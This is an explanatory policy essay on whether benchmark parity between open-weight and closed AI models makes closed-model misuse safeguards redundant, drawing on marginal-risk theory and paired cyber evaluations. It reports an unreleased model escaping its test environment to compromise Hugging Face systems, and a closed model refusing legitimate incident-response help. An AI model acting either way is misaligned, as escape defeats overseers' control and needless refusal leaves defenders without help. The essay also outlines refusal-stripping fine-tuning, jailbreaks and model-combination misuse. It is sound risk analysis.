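# Does an open-weight model with equal benchmark scores give attackers as much help as a closed one?

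## Open-weight models, closed models and the idea of marginal risk

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them has the working model. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only through services that its developer controls.

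Open-weight models now nearly match closed ones on many tests. Some people therefore argue that if a criminal or a terrorist can download a model as good as the closed one, the closed model no longer adds to the danger, and its developer could relax its safeguards against such misuse. Whether they are right depends on what using each kind of model involves and what it means for a model to "add" to a danger.

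### How people use each kind of model

A person using a closed model usually opens an account, then types into a website or an app, or writes software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another). Either way, the text goes to machines that the developer runs or rents, and the model's answer comes back, but the weights stay on those machines.

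Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's service, so the developer can check who customers are before granting access, block requests before the model processes them and block answers before customers get them. It can also keep logs, search them for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can train the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training). These measures against misuse are the model's safeguards, and the developer can change them for every user at once.

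A person can download the weights of an open-weight model from a site such as Hugging Face, but then needs a computer able to run them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three options: the user's own hardware, general-purpose machines rented from a cloud company, and services that specialise in hosting models. Many people download nothing and send requests to a hosted copy, which feels much like using a closed model, although the developer's position is quite different.

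| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | What the developer can do about misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model on the developer's service | The developer | Check identities, filter, log, close accounts, update the model for everyone |
| Open-weight model on its developer's own service | The developer | The same, but only for customers who stay on that service |
| Open-weight model on another company's hosting service | The hosting company | Ask the host to monitor or block |
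| Open-weight model on rented cloud machines | The user; the cloud company knows its customer but not necessarily which model is running | Very little |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The user alone | Nothing |

The only safeguards that remain when someone downloads a model's weights are those trained into the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, and it has some credibility because the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself. Identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all require users to reach the model through the developer. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, can undo it with a small number of harmful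 examples. Tse and colleagues note that attackers don't each need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the refusals and post the altered model for anyone to download.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who already have the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central copy to delete.

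These safeguards don't fully prevent misuse of closed models. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which can also weaken the refusals. Monitoring is difficult too, because the developer has to recognise misuse in the logs. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model to look for flaws in a piece of software, a request that might come from either a defender or an attacker. A closed developer therefore has control that an open-weight developer lacks, but that control is incomplete, and the size of the gaps has to be measured.

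### Benchmarks, uplift and risk

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An open-weight and a closed model have capability parity on a stated set of benchmarks if they get similar scores at a stated date. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a case from August 2025 in which OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on hands-on biology knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open-weight models usually reach parity after the closed model's release, and this delay is called the capability lag. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the lag at under a year on prominent benchmarks.

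A benchmark score measures a model's performance, but the risk of misuse also depends on who is using the model. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they add a given model to the tools they already have. If a novice would succeed at some task 5% of the time with a search engine, and 8% of the time with the model as well, the uplift is 3 percentage points. The same model might add almost nothing for an expert who would succeed 90% of the time without it, so no model has a single uplift figure that applies to everyone.

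Risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage they do. Absolute risk is the total expected harm associated with a model, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the expected harm the model adds relative to a stated baseline. For example, the absolute risk of a corner shop that sells fireworks is the number of burns expected each year from fireworks bought there. Its marginal risk is the number of burns that closing the shop would prevent, which may be much smaller because some customers would go to a shop in the next street. If all of them would buy the same fireworks there, the marginal risk is zero, even though the absolute risk is unchanged.

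Under that definition, a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines that AI developers might use: what a human can do unaided, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts the choices into two groups: a world without modern AI and a world that already contains the most dangerous models available. The same new model can look alarming against one and harmless against the other. According to that paper, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

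### Where marginal risk entered the debate

The idea came into AI policy as a defence against loose claims about open models. People would show that an open language model could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others would reply that Wikipedia could too. A policy brief by Bommasani and others had already urged people to think about open models relative to closed models and older technology, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records. Kapoor and colleagues turned the advice into a procedure with six steps:

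1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged that the open models of early 2024 added little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers had long had other tools for the job. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop, where no developer's guardrail could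 stop them.

The US government took up the same idea a few months later, after a presidential order asked for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), which wrote the report, counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models or other technology such as search engines, and added by future releases to the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency found such risks hard to assess on the evidence of the time, and recommended that the government monitor them but not restrict the open weights then available.

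Both documents are about what open-weight models add to a world that already has closed models and the internet. In the argument about parity, the open-weight model is the baseline and the question is what the closed model adds. The same vocabulary fits both questions, but the decision is different. In 2024 it was whether to allow releases that nobody could take back. Now it is how strictly a company should guard a service that it still runs. A company that loosens its filters can tighten them later, though it cannot take back the help that people got in the meantime.

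In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe merely because it is closed, and told analysts to test its defences. That advice still holds after the reversal. By the same reasoning, nobody should assume that public weights alone mean a model gives an attacker as much help as its benchmark scores indicate.

### The inference from parity

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

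1. An open-weight model matches a closed model on tests.
2. So the open-weight model gives attackers the same help as the closed one.
3. So the closed model adds nothing to the risk of misuse, because anyone it turns away can use the open-weight model.
4. So the closed model's safeguards protect no one, and its developer can relax them.

Williams and colleagues criticise the marginal-risk argument but grant that it has intuitive appeal, since a company may wonder why it should spend time and money on measures that leave the world no safer. Several developers have included versions of the argument in their safety policies. Some of these policies have changed since Williams and colleagues surveyed them in October 2025. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy in early 2026, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported.

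Each "so" depends on something that the line before it does not establish. Getting from step 1 to step 2 requires turning a model that scores well into one that is useful for an attack. Part of this work is elicitation, which means getting the best performance from a model through prompting, tools or further training. Another part is agent software, which gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can carry out long tasks. Two models with equal scores may need very different amounts of both. Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires the attacker to switch models, which takes money, skill and time and risks exposure. Step 3 also assumes that using the two models together helps an attacker no more than using the better one alone.

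Some critics object to marginal risk itself as a way of counting harm. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* describes hypothetical laboratories that do dangerous virus research with poor security, each of which could excuse itself by pointing at the others. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where no regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. NTIA, which relied on marginal risk throughout its report, said that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release one more.

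Some fields, however, routinely compare new systems with what already exists. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A developer deciding what safety work to do next month also needs to know what that work would change. The critics are mostly asking how much total risk society should tolerate, which marginal risk was never meant to measure. Step 3 could therefore be true or false whether or not their objection is right.

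### Two comparisons that people confuse

"The closed model adds nothing" can mean two things, depending on the state of its safeguards.

One comparison is between the open-weight model and the closed model as deployed, with its filters, refusals and account checks switched on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a 2026 test by the nonprofit SaferAI that comes close to this. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. An attacker choosing between these two models at the time, who knew no way around the refusals, would have got more help from GLM-5.2, even though it was the weaker model.

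The other comparison is between the open-weight model and the closed model with its safeguards relaxed. This is the relevant comparison for step 4, because the developer would be relaxing those safeguards if it acted on the argument.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Say that 10 attacks of some kind succeed each year in a world where attackers have only the open-weight model. A company then offers an equally capable closed model with strong safeguards, and the number stays at 10. As deployed, the closed model has a marginal risk of zero. Now the company relaxes the safeguards. If the number is still 10, they were protecting no one and the argument is correct. If it rises to 14, perhaps because the closed model is easier to use, then the safeguards had been preventing four attacks a year. In general,

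value of the safeguards = expected harm with the closed model relaxed − expected harm with the closed model as deployed,

with the open-weight model available in both worlds. A finding of zero for the model as deployed cannot settle this, since good safeguards would produce that same zero. The fireworks shop might cause no extra burns among children precisely because it checks ages at the till.

This confusion arises easily because open-weight and closed models are usually assessed differently. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from its weights, while a closed model can be judged as its provider runs it. That approach is sensible for deciding whether to release weights, but deciding whether to relax a closed model's safeguards also requires measuring what the model would do without them. *AI Companies Should Report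 Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, since either set alone can mislead, and finds that they rarely test both versions. Without the "before" results, outsiders have to guess from ordinary benchmark scores what a closed model would do with its safeguards relaxed, which is probably one reason the argument relies so heavily on parity on those benchmarks.

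## Theory: when equal capability would mean equal uplift

Suppose the guess from benchmark scores is right, and the closed model without its safeguards would perform exactly as well as the open-weight one. Misuse could still rise when the developer relaxes those safeguards. Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, list three conditions that would have to hold for it to stay the same, and give a verdict on each:

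- **Awareness:** attackers know about the rival model that would help them. Questionable.
- **Low switching costs:** attackers can move to the rival model with little friction. Questionable.
- **No complementarities:** using the two models together helps attackers no more than using one. Unlikely to hold.

They had rival models of every kind in mind, including closed ones, and they don't claim the list is complete. They reached their verdicts mostly by argument and gave only one per condition, covering all attackers. That is a problem because a condition that holds for a state laboratory can fail badly for a teenager with a laptop.

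We can split attackers into three groups. Novices make a few attempts with a tool they already know, then give up. Persistent amateurs have no professional training but will spend weeks reading guides and trying again. Skilled, funded groups have engineers and often had a plan before they started using a model.

Tse and colleagues instead sort people by what they can do to a model. Ordinary users run the models they find, skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agent software for it, and well-resourced actors can match a developer's own staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sorts people by what they could do with a weapon, and separates those with something like an undergraduate science degree from teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. A person may have one kind of skill without the other. For example,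 a trained virologist may never have rented a server and would be a novice at switching models.

### Awareness

Williams and colleagues imagine a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. The terrorist may not know which available model is the most dangerous, and may settle for a better-known but less useful one. If that model's developer then lowers its safeguards, the terrorist gets further without having heard of the more dangerous model.

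An attacker has to know that a particular model exists, that it is good enough for the job, and that it will answer. The general idea that open-weight models are easier to manipulate is no longer specialist knowledge. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explained it to a mass audience in October 2026. A persistent amateur can find the specifics in an afternoon of searching, and a skilled group will have found them long ago. So attackers' lack of awareness protects mainly against novices, and probably less each month. A developer can also remove this protection by accident, because if a famous model dropped its safeguards, many people would learn from the news that it could now help them.

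### Switching costs

Williams and colleagues think switching between models is easy in most cases. They consider moving from a closed model to an open-weight one a likely exception, because models differ in how much computing power they need and how hard they are to set up. Tse and colleagues agree about the largest models. They expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning those models takes so much hardware and expertise.

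An incident from July 2026 gives some idea of the friction. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, Hugging Face's staff first asked their usual closed model to help investigate, but it refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed their response, even though few organisations know open-weight models better. Talos adds that running such models in-house is unrealistic for most security teams.

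This evidence applies only partly to attackers. Hugging Face was in the middle of an emergency, when an hour matters, but most attackers choose their own timetable. Setting up a model is also mostly a one-time task. Spending two weekends on it makes little difference to a persistent amateur who then works for six months, though a novice who would have spent one evening on the whole project may never start. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's refusals, and that the worry is about highly motivated people.

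For novices, then, much depends on whether someone else has already removed an open-weight model's refusals and put it on a website. If so, switching to it is about as easy as opening a new tab, and novices need no hardware of their own to run it. The site's operator can see the requests, which may deter a careful attacker but is less likely to deter novices, who are not usually careful.

Skilled groups may even be better off switching from a closed model to an open-weight one. They can afford the machines to run it, and running it on their own hardware leaves no record with anyone else. A group planning a serious attack might well choose the open-weight model over an equally good closed one for that reason alone.

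### Complementarity

Having two models with the same score is better than having one if they are good at different things.

Suppose an attack has four steps, all of which have to work. One model succeeds at the four steps 90%, 90%, 50% and 50% of the time, and the other succeeds 50%, 50%, 90% and 90% of the time. Both average 70%, so a benchmark covering the four steps would give them equal scores. Used alone, either model completes the whole attack about 20% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). An attacker who uses each model for the steps it is good at succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), roughly three times as often as with either model alone.

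The numbers are invented and generous. They hold only if the steps are independent and the attacker can tell which model to trust with each step. Real models probably resemble each other more than these two do, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, and combining models with the same weaknesses helps little. But even a small gain makes the condition fail, so "unlikely" seems right to me only as a verdict on *zero* gain.

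Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that combining models can enable misuse that neither model enables alone, even when the stronger one still refuses harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues mention that attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Attackers can get both of these gains while the closed model's safeguards are still on, so relaxing the safeguards would not add them. The decision about safeguards therefore depends on the *extra* gain from pairing the open-weight model with an unguarded closed model instead of a guarded one. Complementarity weakens the claim that the closed model adds nothing, but it also shows that refusals stop less than developers might hope.

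Novices will rarely gain much from a second model, because they won't know which answers to check. Persistent amateurs seem better placed, since they can try one model where the other gets stuck. Skilled groups are best able to split a task between models, but their own people can also cover a model's weak spots, so it is hard to say in general how much, if at all, a second model helps them.

### A formula and an example

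A simple formula can illustrate the conditions, though nobody has measured its terms. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as still unclear.

marginal risk of relaxing the safeguards = the sum, over all attackers, of harm × (chance of success with both models available − chance of success with the open-weight model alone)

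"Both models available" means that the closed model has no safeguards. The formula treats the closed model with safeguards as useless to attackers, which slightly overstates how well the safeguards work. If some attackers already get past them, the real difference is smaller.

To see what parity does to the bracket, take one attacker and four probabilities:

- *n* is the chance of success with neither model.
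- *m* is the chance with one model working. Parity means that *m* is the same for both models.
- *b* is the chance with both models working together.
- *a* is the chance that the attacker gets the open-weight model working at all, which means both hearing of it and managing to switch.

Assume that anyone can use the closed model. With only the open-weight model around, the attacker succeeds with probability *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *n*. With the unguarded closed model around as well, the probability is *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × *m*. Subtracting gives

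difference = (1 − *a*) × (*m* − *n*) + *a* × (*b* − *m*)

The difference isn't zero even though the calculation assumes perfect parity. The term with (1 − *a*) accounts for awareness and switching, and it disappears if every attacker gets the open-weight model working or if the models give no uplift. The term with (*b* − *m*) accounts for complementarity, and it disappears if two models are no better than one.

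Using the same *m* for both models is a concession. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability tests often miss how attackers behave and the exact path from a capability to a harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which researchers at Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker with that page would still need to get people to visit it. Two models could be equally good at finding the Firefox flaw but differ in how much they help with the rest of the attack.

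Now some invented numbers for one kind of attack over one year, counting expected successes:

| Attackers | How many | Chance of success, open-weight model alone | Expected successes | Chance with unguarded closed model too | Expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| Persistent amateurs | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| Skilled groups | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 |
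| Total | | | 1.1 | | 1.4 |

Relaxing the safeguards adds 0.3 expected successes a year. Two thirds of that comes from novices, even though each one is very unlikely to succeed. For example, their figures would follow if a novice had no chance without a model and a 0.03% chance with either one, but only one in three could get the open-weight model working. The amateurs all have the open-weight model working already and gain a little from using the two models together, while the skilled groups gain nothing.

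Then someone hosts an easy-to-use copy of the open-weight model. Every novice who wants to use it now can, so their chance of success is 0.03% whether or not the closed model has safeguards. The totals become 1.3 and 1.4, and the difference falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The closed model's safeguards have lost two thirds of their value, although neither the models nor their benchmark scores have changed.

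The hosted copy also raised the expected number of successes with the safeguards on, from 1.1 to 1.3. An analyst who looked only at marginal risk would see the closed model becoming less of a problem, even though overall risk rose that year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk can grow undetected in this way when the baseline keeps shifting.

Whether 0.3 is a lot depends on the attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, an extra 0.3 releases of a dangerous pathogen a year would be catastrophic, while the same increase in successful phishing scams would hardly matter.

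The table also counts every success as equally harmful. Suppose a skilled group's success does 20 times the damage of a novice's, and using both models raises each skilled group's chance of success from 10% to 10.5%. That adds only 0.025 expected successes, but they do as much damage as 0.5 novice successes, which is more than everything else in the example combined. Dismissing the risk from skilled groups therefore requires very high confidence that they gain nothing.

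The number of attackers might change too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from experts and from language models playing experts. They let AI affect how many people attack, how often each one tries, how often they succeed, and how much damage they do. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The study compared AI use with little or no AI use, and they advise against relying on the exact figures. Still, the results are a reason to distrust a formula in which only the chance of success can change. If another 500 novices tried because the unguarded closed model was available, the difference with the hosted copy in place would be 0.25 instead of 0.1.

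### Do safeguards only redirect attackers?

Defenders of the inference can reasonably reply that a determined attacker will use the least guarded model that can do the job. If the closed model refuses, the attacker uses the open-weight one, and the attack goes ahead. On this view, the closed model's safeguards change which model attackers use but barely change how many attacks succeed.

Saxe (2026) makes the case well for cybersecurity in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful than closed ones by removing the refusals and fine-tuning them for attacks. Attackers also have little reason to rely on a closed model whose developer employs teams to detect and block them. He adds that skilled, well-funded teams can already break into any organisation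 they like with traditional techniques, which in the terms above means that *m* − *n* is small for the people who do the most damage. Cisco Talos reports, without citing a source, that state-backed groups moved to models on their own machines after the developers of closed models banned them.

Safeguards also hinder defenders, which the formula leaves out. When a closed model refuses to help a security analyst take apart a piece of malware, the analyst has to do the work by hand, while the attacker faces no such delay. So the help to defenders from relaxing the safeguards could outweigh any added misuse.

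Most of this argument seems right for skilled groups. They know about the alternatives and can switch easily, so all they can gain from an unguarded closed model is complementarity. The argument has problems when it is extended to everyone else.

The word "determined" limits the claim a great deal, because some customers turned away from the fireworks shop go home instead of trying the next street. Any one person who gives up that easily would almost certainly never manage a serious attack, but the example has a thousand of them, and together they account for 0.2 of the 0.3.

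Saxe's point about monitoring also depends on the developer continuing to monitor. Attackers avoid closed models because someone is watching. If the developer stopped watching, they would have no reason to stay away, so their current absence is poor evidence of what they would do then. Saxe wants closed models to offer strong cyber capabilities widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response when something goes wrong. That is a case for loosening refusals while keeping the other safeguards.

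The case for relaxing a closed model's refusals while keeping its monitoring may be stronger than it first looks. An attacker whom the closed model refuses can move from a service where the developer might notice misuse to an open-weight model on a computer where nobody will. If the developer relaxed the refusals and kept the monitoring, some attackers would come back and get caught, and for them the difference in the formula could be negative. The size of this effect depends on how often developers recognise misuse when they see it, and whether they do so before or after the harm.

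The argument is also weak on timing, because redirection leaves an attacker no worse off only if an equally good model is available. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight model scores about where the best closed ones stood six or seven months earlier on an index of cyber tests. An attacker turned away from the newest closed model therefore ends up with a weaker one, so the argument covers, at most, closed models that are already half a year old.

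*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected systems as part of the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. This concern applies less to an open-weight model that is already out, since a closed developer can't bring the weights back, and more to the next open-weight model. Tse and colleagues write that an open-weight release adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. An unguarded closed model would make more capabilities cheap and accessible. The closed developer could then point to the open-weight model to justify relaxing its safeguards, and the next open-weight developer could point to the relaxed closed model to justify a release. Each step might be small and would be correct on its own terms, but Williams and colleagues fear that safety standards would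 erode in much this way.

Whoever makes these estimates may also have a stake in the result. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a company that may relax its commitments when the marginal risk is small has an incentive to argue that the risk is small even when it isn't. Because these terms are so hard to measure, the company could make that argument without lying, by picking the lower end of each range.

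### Accidents are different

When redirection works, it works because attackers go looking for harmful help, which people who come to harm by accident don't do. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice, or whose delusions get worse over weeks of conversation with one, was using their usual model, so it makes no difference to them that a more dangerous one is available for download.

Accident risk grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a closed model has 100 million users, and with its safeguards one in 10 million suffers a serious harm each year, or 10 people. If relaxing the safeguards raises the rate to one in 2 million, 50 people are harmed. The additional 40 are harmed whether or not an unguarded open-weight model exists, even one with the same flaw and accident rate, because they use the closed model. Williams and colleagues give this as a reason why total risk could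 rise even if misuse stayed flat.

Open-weight models also have accident risks. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that a flaw in a popular open-weight model spreads to the products built on it. Unlike a fix to a closed model, a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. If anything, this gives closed developers more reason to maintain their protections, because each fix does more good.

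Williams and colleagues think the risk of losing control of an AI system would add up in a similar way. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two could have a nearly 2% chance, assuming the risks are independent. *Marginal risk is BS* points out that developers use similar technology, so if one system is safe, the others are more likely to be safe too. The second model would then add less than its full 1%.

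How much this counts against relaxing safeguards depends on which ones the developer would relax. A filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens doesn't protect a user in a mental health crisis, and a developer could remove it without changing the accident rate. Training a model to comply more readily with whatever users ask could increase both misuse and accidents.

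## Paired tests: whether models with similar scores perform alike

The formula in the last section gives both models the same chance of success, *m*. Testers can check how realistic that is by giving an open-weight and a closed model the same tasks and seeing whether models that tie on one kind of task also tie on another. The best tests involve hacking, because nobody can safely let a model attempt an attack with a pathogen, but a tester can build a network of computers, let a model attack it and count the steps the model completes.

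### A tie on short tasks and a gap on a long one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the clearest comparison. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models that were several months older.

One part of the study uses 70 short tasks that test skills such as attacking a website or taking a program apart to see how it works. AISI grades the tasks by who could normally do them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

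The other part uses simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on the short tasks | Lag | Closest match on the 32-step attack | Lag |
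| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks. In the long attack, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It stalled there, a difference from Opus 4.6 that had not shown up in the short tasks.

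The lags are approximate. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so an open-weight model that matches Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 has a lag three months longer, even if the difference in performance is small. AISI also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks, although results on the other networks were broadly similar. The short-task result seems solid because each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its short tasks and 20 times as many tokens.

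AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its figures slightly underestimate what they can do. These models were also much cheaper to run and rarely refused. AISI can't tell why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have had the skill but lost track of a long plan. An attacker could get past the first problem by doing that step themselves. Getting past the second would take better agent software or constant supervision.

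### Reliability over many steps

Two models that nearly tie on short tasks can differ widely on long ones. Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which have to work, and a model gets one try at each. A model that scores 99% on a test of single steps would finish the whole task 0.99³² ≈ 72% of the time, while a model that scores 97% would finish it 0.97³² ≈ 38% of the time.

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a newer open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on The Last Ones. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 runs, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in 6 and 7 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard, reversing the same calculation would give success rates of about 93% per step for K3 and between 98% and 99% for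 the closed models.

The steps aren't equally hard. K3 reached step 17 on average, but a model with a 7% chance of failing at every step would average only about 12, so K3's failures probably cluster at a few hard steps later in the attack. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Ten runs is also a small sample. A model with a true completion rate of 30% would complete at most one run in about 15% of such tests.

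Retries can close most of the gap. If a model notices each failure and can try that step once more, a 97% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and it finishes the whole task 97% of the time. The better model finishes 99.7% of the time. A small difference in reliability therefore matters most when the model doesn't notice its mistakes or when they do lasting damage, such as a clumsy login attempt that alerts a security team. AISI's networks have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can fail and try again without consequence. On a well-defended network, every model would do worse, and the less reliable ones might fall further behind than these tests suggest.

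When a model gets stuck, a skilled attacker can also complete that step and let the model continue. Novices usually can't, so the gap on long tasks matters most for them and for persistent amateurs. A skilled group would split the attack into short tasks anyway, so the models' equal performance on short tasks may better indicate how much each would help that group.

The security company Irregular found some evidence that a lack of persistence was part of GLM-5.2's problem. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but never solved a challenge in a set of long tasks. Kimi K3 did better because it kept track of credentials and systems through repeated setbacks. On a harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

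Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, draws the broader lesson from AISI's study that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if open-weight models were slightly less reliable at each step and the difference added up over 32 steps.

### Equal at finding flaws, unequal at using them

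Hacking takes several skills, and models can tie on one while differing on another. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses.

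*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on this benchmark, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The gap was wider at the last stage, running arbitrary code. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never reached this stage, whereas the best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Someone who wants to take over computers needs to reach it, so K3's points for partial progress on this test overstate its value to them.

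Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows the same split in the company's own figures. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The CyberGym scores alone would make the two models look equal in cybersecurity.

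GLM-5.3 is still far better at building exploits than the open-weight models of the summer. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran several models on 100 of its own exploit-building tasks, according to a September passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. GLM-5.3 gained full control over what a program did next in 4% of trials, and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, did so in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. AISI had counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and had warned that its July results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. On this narrow skill, the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly repeated it within about five months.

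### How many months behind

Several groups estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Their results range from about two to ten months, partly because they measure different things.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it compared the best open-weight and best closed scores since January 2023 and measured how much later open-weight models reached each level. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch rounds to three.

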